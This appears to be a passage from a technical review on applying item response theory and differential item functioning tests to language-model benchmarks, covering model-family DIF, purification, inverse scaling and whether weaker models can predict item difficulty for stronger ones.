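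The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 items. Logistic regression, with an added requirement for a minimum improvement in fit, flagged 20. Two chemistry experts then examined the chemistry items that logistic regression had flagged. Compared with students who had similar scores, chatbots did better on questions with a firm rule and a tempting misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did worse on diagrams with missing parts and on calculations with several steps.

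The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression give opposite directions for all 20 items that both flagged. On chemistry question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot answers were right, but the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as favouring chatbots. An item can show DIF in favour of the group with the lower raw score, but two tests of the same data should not disagree on direction every time. The signs in the Mantel-Haenszel results are probably reversed, since the raw scores fit the directions from logistic regression.

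To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression flagged no items on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three, all of which correlated poorly with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend screening out such items first. The same check is easy to run with language models, but it doesn't account for one source of error. The 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six models, and so from far fewer independent solvers than the random samples, in which each sheet came from a different person.

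### Purifying the matching items

Both tests match solvers of equal ability by their scores on other items, but some of those items may have DIF themselves. Suppose 30 of 100 items are one logit harder for group 2. Solvers in group 2 will then score as if their ability were about 0.3 logits lower, so the analyst will match them with weaker solvers from group 1. The 70 items without DIF will therefore seem about 0.3 logits easier for group 2, and the other 30 will seem only about 0.7 logits harder.

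Purification reduces this error. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, sorts the solvers again by the new score and retests all the items, including those removed. This is repeated until the flagged set stops changing or a fixed number of rounds is reached. In the example, removing the right 30 items would bring the estimated group difference on the sound items back to zero. But if most items are faulty in the same direction, purification may remove the sound ones. And if every item were one logit harder for group 2, no test of this kind would detect it, because the data would look the same as if group 2 were one logit less able.

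Matching has another weakness when the groups differ in average ability. The weak group's highest scorers were probably a little lucky, and the strong group's lowest scorers were probably a little unlucky. Suppose the groups' average abilities are −1 and 1 logits, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability. Among solvers who score at the midpoint, those from the strong group are then about 0.4 logits better on average. An item without DIF would therefore look harder for the weak group, by almost enough to reach class B. On a benchmark with thousands of items, the scores contain much less noise, so this bias nearly disappears. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* is also reassuring about matching on observed scores in large samples, even when the groups' ability distributions differ.

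Different slopes can cause false alarms too. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) starts from Holland and Thayer's result that, under the Rasch model, an item with the same curve in both groups passes the Mantel-Haenszel test. This result depends on items having equal slopes, and in many benchmarks they don't.

### DIF between model families

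The largest test of DIF between language models compares families, which are groups of models built on the same base. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether the ranking of models changes when a benchmark keeps only the items with the least DIF. They used stored answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), HellaSwag, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. They sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

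A single total score is a crude way to match such models, because one may be better at law and another at chemistry. Zheng and Yang adjusted for many abilities at once. They put the right and wrong answers into a table of items by models and corrected each item for its average success rate. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarising a large table, to give every model a position on K dimensions and every item a weight on each. This "spectral" method approximates a multidimensional IRT model but is much quicker to compute. They chose K by how well it predicted answers from held-out models, which gave between 8 and 128 dimensions. The procedure did not use the family labels.

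With the predictions from those dimensions held fixed, they fitted

logit(P) = η + b + δ,

where η is the prediction from the model's abilities, b is the item's easiness and δ is an extra effect for each family on that item. An item's DIF is the difference between its largest and smallest family effect. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF. They made this selection separately within each subject and level of easiness and reweighted the items, so that the shorter test had the same mix as the full one.

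Many models on public sites are variants uploaded by the same person or company. Zheng and Yang split these owners into two halves, chose items using the answers of one half's models, and ranked the other half's models on those items. They then swapped the halves, so no model was ranked on items that its owner's models had helped select.

Model rankings on the full and low-DIF tests were close, with Kendall's tau between .900 and .948. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, and .900 means the two rankings disagree on the order of about one pair of models in twenty. The order of models with nearly equal scores was much less stable. Zheng and Yang took pairs from different families whose full-test scores were at most one percentage point apart, and counted how often the lower-scoring model came out ahead on the low-DIF test. Dropping half of any benchmark will reverse some close pairs, so they also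 drew 1,000 random tests of the same length and mix for comparison.

| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed on low-DIF test | Reversed on random tests (median) | Excess, spectral method | Excess, direct IRT fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points | 23.1 points |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points | 7.5 points |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points | 9.2 points |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points | 12.0 points |
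| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points | 2.7 points |

On four benchmarks, removing the items with the most DIF reversed far more near-ties than removing items at random. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point over a model from another family predicted which model would lead on the low-DIF test little better than a coin toss. On WinoGrande, removing high-DIF items reversed no more near-ties than random removal with either method. WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, and even keeping a random half of them reversed a third of the near-ties.

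For the last column, Zheng and Yang checked their results by fitting a multidimensional IRT model directly instead of using the spectral method. The excess remained on the same four benchmarks but fell by more than half on BBH and MMLU. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is much less certain.

Differences between families explain only part of the excess. Near-ties within one family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random tests, so the low-DIF items differ from the rest in some way that affects all models. The extra effect for pairs from different families ranged from 6.7 to 18.0 points across the four benchmarks. No family gained consistently from the change of items. *Differential Item Functioning*, a chapter on the statistics of testing, describes how DIF in opposite directions can cancel out over a whole test, which would help explain why the overall rankings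 moved so little.

The family effects on single items matter more for estimating difficulty, and they were partly repeatable. When Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in the two halves of owners, the typical correlation ranged from .308 on HellaSwag to .589 on BBH. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% by chance. WinoGrande's effects were as repeatable as the others', so a benchmark can have real DIF without unstable near-ties. The researchers also had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched items without knowing which were which. No broad type of content explained the difference. So a team can find some of these items from models' answers, but probably not by reading the questions.

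### Is it DIF or a second ability?

An item that favours Qwen models may simply require something they are better at. If a test is mostly algebra and Qwen models are strong in geometry, they will do better on the geometry items than other models with the same overall score. Those items are not faulty, and removing them would hide a real difference. Zeinfeld and colleagues concede that this may explain some of their results, since their tests mixed visual and computational questions.

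Whether two models count as equally able depends on the mix of questions in the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) points out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Two models with the same total score are therefore matched far more on law than on chemistry, and a chemistry question can show DIF simply because the test has so few others like it.

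Zheng and Yang respond by matching models on many dimensions, so that a geometry item no longer counts as DIF if geometry is one of them. This answers much of the objection, but not all. In five of the ten fits, new answers were still predicted best with the largest number of dimensions they could try, which suggests that the adjustment left some structure out. They also tried to swap each low-DIF item for another that made nearly the same demands on ability. On MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, close matches covered less than 0.3% of the low-DIF test's weight, so they could not rule out that the low-DIF test measures a somewhat different mix of skills.

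Adjusting for more dimensions also has a drawback, because a dimension may reflect something other than an ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) placed 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items on a map. A model's chance of success on an item depended on the model's overall performance, the item's easiness and the distance between the two on the map, with a shorter distance meaning a higher chance. The items of one navigation task fell into two clusters, the 145 questions whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes", because the map reflected which answers models tend to favour.

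In a separate experiment with 18 models, this pattern was stronger when the evaluator scored option labels such as A or B than when it scored the text of the options. Luo and colleagues describe two models whose total scores differed by only 14 items. Removing the estimated effect of answer habits from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings. If a statistical adjustment treats a tendency to answer "Yes" as an ability, it will hide the items affected by that tendency, which a DIF test should flag.

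A team that reuses difficulty estimates will predict too high a pass rate if the target model does 0.8 logits worse on an item than its overall ability implies, whether the cause is weak geometry or an odd answer format. But the remedy depends on the cause. If geometry is a second ability, the team can estimate the target's geometry separately from a few geometry items and correct the predictions for all the others. If the cause is a quirk of that one item, the team can only drop the item or measure the target on it directly.

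Sühr and colleagues take a stricter view. They adopt the definition of invariance by the psychometrician William Meredith, which requires that

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here F is the distribution of answers X, ξ is the trait and g is the group. Once the trait is known, knowing the group must not improve the prediction of any answer. They argue that researchers should test this condition before treating a language model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait, and they raise the same issue for comparisons between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found frequent violations when language models imitated individual people on a 44-item personality questionnaire. In eight comparisons between pairs of models, between 15 and 22 items differed significantly in how strongly they reflected the trait, which is the counterpart of discrimination in IRT.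 Personality items have no right answers, so these counts are weak evidence about maths problems.

A curriculum also doesn't need full invariance, because it can tolerate shifts in difficulty that are smaller than the gaps between its levels. But every shift directly causes an error in a predicted success rate.

### Weak and strong models rarely overlap

Comparisons between families work because each family has both weak and strong members. When the groups are instead weak models and strong models, there may be no models of equal ability to compare. For example, if the groups' average abilities are 2 logits apart and abilities within each group have a standard deviation of half a logit, only about 2% of each group lies on the other group's side of the midpoint between the averages.

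In the Mantel-Haenszel formula, C and D are both zero for a band with no solvers from group 2, so the band adds nothing to either sum. If no band contains both groups, the odds ratio is 0/0.

Logistic regression can be more misleading, because it may still return a number. It extends each group's curve into a range where that group has no solvers, so the estimated DIF depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students a test written by GPT-4o. They split the students at the median ability, so no one in the "high" group had the same ability as anyone in the "low" group, then tested for DIF between the groups while controlling for ability. For one question, they found a shift of 76.61 logits (p = 0.0041), which corresponds to an odds ratio 34 digits long, and suggested that the item may be biased. It is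 far more likely that the fit had no finite solution. A developer who labels models "weak" and "strong" by their score and runs the same test could get the same kind of result.

Analysts can avoid needing solvers of equal ability in both groups by using anchor items to link the groups' difficulty scales. They then check how far each remaining item's difficulty has shifted. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) did this for translated benchmarks, with about 100 models answering the same questions in up to 11 languages. It used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages, and it corrected for the number of statistical tests. The method cannot show that the anchors are sound, and the alignment hides any shift they all share. *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*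 (Michaelides, 2008) screens shared items for DIF before using them to link tests, but that again requires solvers of equal ability in both groups.

When the groups differ greatly in ability, the anchor method also wrongly flags steep items as having DIF. Suppose most items have a slope of 1, and one has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0. Between a weak model at −1 and a strong model at 1, the log-odds of success rise by 2 on the other items and by 4 on the steep one. Comparing Rasch difficulties would show 2 logits of DIF in favour of strong models, even though the item has the same curve for all models. *DIF detection*, a note comparing Rasch and Mantel-Haenszel methods, reports the same tendency in Rasch comparisons and recommends samples matched on achievement, which are not available here. Fitting the slopes would help if the estimates were reliable. In Dhar and colleagues' maths benchmark,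 however, agreement between languages on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.53 for the order of difficulties and only 0.19 for the order of slopes.

Developers can create some overlap by using checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. An early checkpoint of the strong model may be no better overall than a finished weak model, so the two can be matched in the usual way. Comparing them shows whether the strong model's training data or design made certain items unusually hard for it at that stage. The comparison does not cover anything the model learned later, such as checking its work. Checkpoints from one run also share most of their training, so together they count for little more than one solver.

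A model also doesn't necessarily get better at every item as it develops. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. It proposes generating repeated answers to each item with both versions of a model and checking which changes exceed sampling noise. A developer could do the same with neighbouring checkpoints to see whether items keep their relative difficulty as the model approaches its final ability.

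Another option is to compare model families and treat items with large family effects as risky whenever the source and target come from different families. This uses existing data, but it cannot detect a change that comes with ability in every family. For example, if all strong models reason at length before answering and all weak ones answer immediately, problems with many steps will be relatively easier for strong models of every family, and comparing families would show no DIF on them.

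Once the target exists, the most direct check is an item-fit test on its answers. The team uses the weaker models' calibration to predict the target's pass rate on each item, then compares that prediction with the actual pass rate. If the predicted rate is 88% and the target passes 75% of 64 rollouts, the shortfall is about 3.2 standard errors. With eight rollouts, the same shortfall would be only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance.

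A poor fit shows that the prediction failed, but not why. The item may have differential item functioning (DIF), its slope may be wrong, or the team may have misjudged the target's overall ability, though that would affect most items at once. Jiang and colleagues found that item estimates are unreliable when they come from few models. This matters here because an error in calibrating the item on weak models looks the same as a peculiarity of the target. Results from a single strong model also can't show whether the next one will deviate in the same way.

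None of these methods can test for DIF in items that no weaker model solves. The weaker models' failures set only a lower limit on such an item's difficulty, so there is no difficulty estimate to compare with the target's results. If the target solves the item, it might be easier for strong models than their ability implies, or it might just be slightly too hard for the weaker ones.

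## How far different models agree on what is hard

Most published evidence on whether difficulty carries over between models is about the order of items from easiest to hardest, and much less is about success rates or items that no weaker model solves.

### One ranking from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues produced the largest difficulty ranking, using stored answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on thousands of open models. They fitted the Rasch model separately to six datasets: ARC (school science), GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition problems, hardest level only), BBH, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). The datasets had 756 to 12,032 items, and each fit used 4,354 to 5,870 models. They then sorted the items in each dataset by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins.

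The order hardly changed when fewer of these models were used. Rankings fitted to a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them correlated at 0.998 or higher with the full ranking. But even a random quarter contains over a thousand models, with the same mix of families and strengths as the whole. Sampling error is therefore tiny at this scale, but the result doesn't show whether the weak models alone would produce the same order as the strong ones.

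Kordi and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, whose results were not used in the fit. Their accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because averaging over a bin hides disagreements about single items. If item difficulty for the Qwen3 models correlated at only 0.5 with the fitted difficulty, its average would still rise by about 1.8 standard deviations from the easiest bin to the hardest. The leaderboard also included models as large as Qwen2.5 72B, so the check did not test whether weak models can predict what a clearly stronger model will find hard.

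The estimated difficulty of items that no AI model solved depended heavily on the choice of formula. The Rasch model puts them at the hard end. A four-parameter model, which gives each item its own upper limit on the chance of success, put them near the middle of the scale, in the fifth and sixth bins. If that limit is close to zero, every AI model can be expected to fail the item, whatever its difficulty. The researchers chose the Rasch model partly for this reason, which is sensible, but the answers did not show which placement was right.

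### Human ratings of difficulty

Developers could avoid running source models if people's judgements ranked questions in the same order. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty scores with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of questions and answers. Most correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable across datasets, as reasoning steps correlated at −0.08 in MATH and answer length at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. One question in the hardest bin of ARC was a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

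The researchers checked samples from the hardest bins for wrong answer keys, which could produce such cases, and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five mislabelled questions, under 4% of the bin. The MATH sample contained only the top official level, and this narrow range probably explains some of the weak correlation there. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared pooled Rasch difficulties with all five of MATH's official levels and found a correlation of 0.42.

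Human labels can fail to separate questions that are easy for models from those that are hard. On *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and usage, the median model accuracy was 58% on questions that people had labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The leading models' accuracy did fall modestly, from 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones.

### Training on one level of difficulty

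Kordi and colleagues then used their bins to test whether training at one level of difficulty helps at another. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each on the correct answers from a single bin. They tested the trained model on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with the untrained model's.

Training on one difficulty bin helped most in neighbouring bins, and the gains shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. When the gap was large enough, in either direction, training made the model worse. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, the 14B model did well on nearby easy bins but much worse from the sixth bin on. On BBH, training on the hardest bins reduced accuracy on easy questions. Some datasets did not fit this pattern. On ARC, training produced almost no gain in any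 bin, and on GSM8K the Qwen models improved across a moderate range while the Llama models mostly did not.

Hase and colleagues had reported more transfer in a 2024 study, where training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues suggest that such studies relied on human labels and coarse splits, so their "easy" sets contained items that models find hard. That is plausible given the weak correlations above. But the new experiment has its own confound, because its bins may differ in subject as well as difficulty. BBH is a collection of unrelated tasks, and if its easiest bin is mostly true-or-false logic and its hardest is not, a model trained on one would do badly on the other for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The experiment also covers only supervised training on one bin at a time, so it gives little evidence about a curriculum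 that moves through the levels.

### Open-weight and proprietary models

A developer who calibrates on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may want to use the result for a proprietary one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, compared the two groups using answers from 30 models to 35,550 questions. Their method replaces the item response formula with two rules that feed into each other. A model earns credit for each question it solves, and hard questions are worth more. A question gains difficulty from each model that fails it, and failures by good models count for more. In symbols,

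model score ∝ Σ (question difficulty / number of models that solved it), over the questions the model solved;

question difficulty ∝ Σ (model score / number of questions the model failed), over the models that failed the question.

The computer repeats the two steps, with a small correction that guarantees convergence, until the scores settle.

Difficulties from the open-weight models alone had a rank correlation of 0.96 with those from all 30 models, compared with 0.78 for the proprietary models alone. Both figures overstate how well the two groups agree, because each group is compared with a set that contains it. The corresponding Pearson correlations were 0.94 and 0.84. If the full-set difficulty were a weighted average of the two groups' difficulties, these would imply a correlation of about 0.60 between the groups. EIP scores are not exact averages, so the true figure may differ, but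 0.60 is a better guide than 0.96 to how well difficulties from open-weight models predict the order for proprietary ones.

In the same data, more than 30% of the questions were failed by every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so these models could not rank those questions by difficulty. Across the full pool, fewer than 3% of the questions were solved by all models or by none. At least nine in ten of the questions that every small model failed were therefore solved by at least one larger model. The large models all solved the same 58% of the questions, so they could not rank those by difficulty either.

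Zhang and colleagues also asked 20 people which of two questions was harder, for 70 pairs. EIP matched the majority's choice on 90% of pairs when it used the full pool of models, but on only 39% to 64% when it used models of one size. The 90% agreement looks much better than the evidence on human labels above, but it deserves caution because individual judges agreed with EIP far less often than the majority did. The Rasch model also matched the majority on only 50% of pairs, while a simple count of failures matched it on 63%. With complete data, both methods should give the same order apart from ties, so either many pairs were nearly tied or the Rasch model fit the data poorly.

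### Agreement between single models

Two individual models agree less about what is hard than two pools of models do. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. The solver has to find as many words as possible using only seven given letters, one of which must appear in every word. Five models came from the Qwen3 family, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between two models' scores on the 58 puzzles, averaged over all pairs of models, was 0.457.

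The Qwen models agreed more with each other than with the two proprietary models, but agreement between small and large Qwen models was still modest. The two proprietary models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, agreed most of all. They come from different companies but had similar scores, which suggests that similar ability may matter as much as a shared family. If so, difficulty would be harder to predict across a large gap in ability. There were few puzzles, so these estimates are imprecise. A correlation of 0.457 over 58 puzzles has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.64. The puzzle scores also combine words found with wrong words offered, so they only approximate the right-or-wrong items used in test theory.

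About 10,000 people had attempted each puzzle, so Tuck and Verma could also compare models with people word by word. The correlations between human difficulty and the models' failures ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Models rarely found some words that most people found. For example, 91% of people found "data", but it was missing from 94% of the models' answers. Tuck and Verma suspect that models miss words with unusual letter patterns, such as "loll" and "acai", but they did not test this. People could use hints, which probably raised their success rates.

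An average pairwise correlation of 0.457 and a pooled correlation near 0.9 can describe the same level of agreement. Suppose task difficulties for any two models correlate at 0.457, and the remaining variation is independent across models. The averages of two separate pools of ten models would then correlate at 0.89, because averaging reduces the variation specific to each model. But a team usually has one target model, and averaging the source models does not reduce the target's own variation. The average of ten source models would therefore correlate with the target's difficulties at only 0.64, and an unlimited number of source models would raise that to 0.68.

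Correlations based on one answer per item are harder to interpret. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of four models on whether each got an item right. These figures may overstate how much the models disagree about what is hard, because a difference in ability lowers the correlation even when two models rank the items identically. For example, if a weak model solves half the items and a strong model solves those plus another 30% of the total, their results correlate at only 0.50, even though the weak model solves no item that the strong model misses. Pass rates from repeated rollouts avoid much of this problem.

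Translating a test can change the order of difficulty of its questions, even when the models stay the same. On the 250 translated maths problems of Dhar and colleagues, the correlation between Rasch difficulties in two languages averaged 0.50, and ranged from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. The slopes agreed even less across languages. Noise does not seem to be the main reason, because fits to two separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language. On a translated version of MMLU, science questions kept their order of difficulty better than other questions. These comparisons do not test transfer from weak models to strong ones, but they suggest that difficulties are safer to reuse than slopes.

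### What a high correlation can hide

Overall correlations usually overstate agreement on the hardest items, which matter most for a stronger model. Suppose two models' difficulties correlate at 0.9 across a dataset and follow a bell curve. Among the tenth of items that the first model finds hardest, the correlation is only about 0.65. If the overall correlation is 0.5, the correlation among those items is 0.23. It falls because these items differ little from each other in difficulty, so the same amount of disagreement changes their order more. The correlation is probably even lower in real data, because a weak model's pass rates on these items are mostly zero.

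Adding more models of the same kind also raises the correlation without adding much evidence. If half the variation in difficulty were common to all models and half were specific to each family, two pools of a thousand Qwen models would agree almost perfectly, while a Qwen pool and a Llama pool would correlate at 0.5 however large they were. This is a practical concern because Zheng and Yang measured differences between families.

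How much agreement counts as surprising depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), a paper on whether AI models are too alike, points out that two independent models will often agree if both solve the easy items and fail the hard ones. Once an item response model accounts for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappears. A team using weaker models to estimate difficulty for stronger ones hopes to find the agreement that comes from this shared difficulty.

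Even a correlation of 1 would leave the target's success rates open, since a uniform improvement raises them all without changing the order.

### Inverse scaling

Models can differ on which items are harder, and on some items the stronger model does worse than the weaker one. Interest in such items peaked with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues published its results in 2023.

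*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one winning task, called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the stakes. In the worked examples, good bets happen to win and bad bets happen to lose, but in the test question the outcome does not match the bet's expected value. Models that judge by the outcome get it wrong. Small models scored at about chance, and performance fell below chance at around 10²² operations of training compute, presumably because larger models were better at picking up the misleading pattern.

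Wei and colleagues tested larger models in 2023 and found that many of the curves were U-shaped, with the decline in accuracy reversing at greater scale. Giving the model one worked example, or asking it to reason step by step, also fixed some of the failures. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on the prize tasks fell little or not at all when reasoning models thought for longer, though it also presented new tasks on which accuracy did fall. A U-shaped curve can mislead anyone calibrating on weak models. If two source models are on the falling side, their results would suggest that a stronger target will do worse still, when it may solve the task easily.

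### Does success rise steadily with ability?

The prize tasks came from people looking for failures. Three studies from 2026 looked for similar reversals in ordinary benchmarks.

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families, each on 29,386 questions about images. Within each family, they compared every smaller model with every larger one on each type of question. They counted a reversal if the type had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more of them correctly. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

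Many of the 375 reversals could be due to chance, since only 133 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, but the largest could not. On a set of 150 jigsaw questions, the 4B Qwen3-VL model scored 84% and a 30B model scored 60%. Whether the 30B model is the stronger of the two is debatable, because it uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but a 32B model that uses all of its parameters also trailed the 4B model, by 22 points. Thirteen types of question showed reversals in at least three of the four families. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and question type, accuracy went both up and down as size increased, rather than only down. The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

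In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that models with up to 10 billion parameters had a higher average success rate than those with more than 70 billion on 115 (7.7%) of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Any positive difference counted, so some of these probably arose by chance. When Hakim told seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly, the small models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15, and the large models moved ahead on the GSM8K and MMLU science problems.

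Hakim concludes that long responses lead large models away from right answers. Selection explains part of the change, because problems chosen for an unusual gap tend to show a smaller gap under any new prompt. But selection should also have lowered the small models' scores, and they fell by only 3 points while the large models gained 26. So brevity probably did help. If so, some of these reversals came from the prompt, and a team could remove them by changing it.

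The most careful test of single items is in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* by Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026). They ranked six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by overall accuracy on each benchmark and collected 20 answers per model to every item. For each item, they fitted the best curve of pass rates that never falls as models get stronger. For example, if one model passes an item 18 times out of 20 and the next stronger one passes it 10 times, the curve gives both a pass rate of 70%. The test measures how much less likely the observed answers are under this curve than under the models' actual pass rates. It flags an item if a difference that large would occur by chance at most about 5% of the time. They repeated this with six Qwen2.5 models and with a mixed set of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models.

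| Benchmark | Items flagged, Qwen3 | Items flagged, Qwen2.5 | Items flagged, mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

On MATH, stronger models succeed more often on nearly all items, and the number of exceptions is close to the expected number of false positives. On GPQA, about half the items don't follow this pattern. One weak model's pass rates are therefore much more reliable for ranking competition maths problems by difficulty than for ranking graduate science questions. The jump on GSM8K in the last column also suggests that models agree more on what is hard within a family than between families.

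An item can be flagged because of a dip between two mid-ranked models of nearly equal ability, even if the strongest model does no worse than the weakest. Individual flags also depend on which models are included. With only three of the six models, including the weakest and the strongest, 65.6% to 94.8% of items kept the same verdict. The shares of flagged items across whole benchmarks are more reliable than the verdicts on single items.

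Some of the flagged items were faulty. Hu and colleagues examined one case from each benchmark and found duplicate options, wrong reference answers and a question that did not make clear which person or thing it meant. A wrong reference answer can make stronger models score worse than weaker ones, because they give the correct answer more often and it is marked wrong. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses this idea to find wrong reference answers. It checks whether success on one item rises with success on the others, and treats the opposite relationship as a sign of a possible error. Checking for these errors first helps avoid mistaking a faulty item for one that strong models find harder.

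Lucky guesses can also obscure the order of difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' data, hard questions made up 15.6% of a 1B Llama model's correct answers and 11.1% of an 8B model's, although the 8B model was right five times as often overall. Under the Rasch model, this share should rise with ability. Guessing on multiple-choice questions is a likely cause of the discrepancy, since a weak model guesses right about as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

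### Predicting stronger models item by item

The most direct test would fit difficulties on weaker models alone and then check them against a stronger model on each item. None of these studies does this, but two others come close. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) predicts how unseen models will do on single items. It randomly divides 65 models into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, and repeats this 20 times. Because the division is random, strong models end up in both groups, and the method seldom has to predict beyond the range of abilities it was fitted on.

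*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) divides models by date, using those from one half-year to predict those from the next. It tests how well the newer models' work on items that the three best older models all solve predicts their ability on the remaining items. This is closer to a developer's situation. However, it predicts overall ability rather than results on single items, and it takes item difficulties from a global fit instead of estimating them from the older models alone.

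A full test could use the leaderboard answers that Kordi and colleagues collected. A researcher would rank the models on one half of the items, then use only the weaker models to estimate the difficulty of the items in the other half. Leaving out the middling models would create a clear gap in ability between the weaker and stronger groups. No model family should appear in both groups, because shared quirks would make the predictions look too good. The researcher would estimate each strong model's ability from a few items that the weaker models had also answered, then predict its chance of success on each remaining item.

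The researcher would need separate scores for order, success rates and unsolved items. The score for order is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, both overall and within the hardest tenth of items. For success rates, the researcher would compare predicted and observed pass rates. A useful prediction should be more accurate than assuming the target passes every item at its average rate, but it cannot be expected to beat a second set of rollouts from the target. This comparison would need new rollouts because stored leaderboard answers contain only one attempt per item. The fit does not rank items that every weak model failed, but the researcher can still count how many of them the strong models solve and see how that share grows with the gap in ability.

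## Asking weaker models to judge difficulty without solving the task

A weak model may fail every attempt at many of the items meant for a stronger model, so its pass rates cannot rank those items by difficulty. But people can often tell that a problem is hard without being able to solve it. If models can too, a developer could ask the weak model to judge how hard the items are.

Most researchers who have asked models to judge difficulty without solving the task wanted to predict how hard exam questions are for people, because testing new questions on students is slow and risks leaking the questions. How hard a task is for people often correlates only weakly with how hard it is for models, so accurate predictions for students are weak evidence that the method would work for a stronger model.

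### Direct ratings

The simplest method is to show the judge one question and ask it to rate the difficulty as a number. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, from 1 to 10. It compared the ratings with the official item response theory (IRT) difficulties, which come from students' answers. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but rated them as easier than students found them.

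*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found the same bias, with difficulty ratings bunched at the low end. Newer models were not better at estimating difficulty. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the questions' difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1. A model that solves a question easily may miss what makes it hard for students. A weak model judging questions for a stronger one could make the opposite mistake and rate questions as hard when the stronger model finds them easy.

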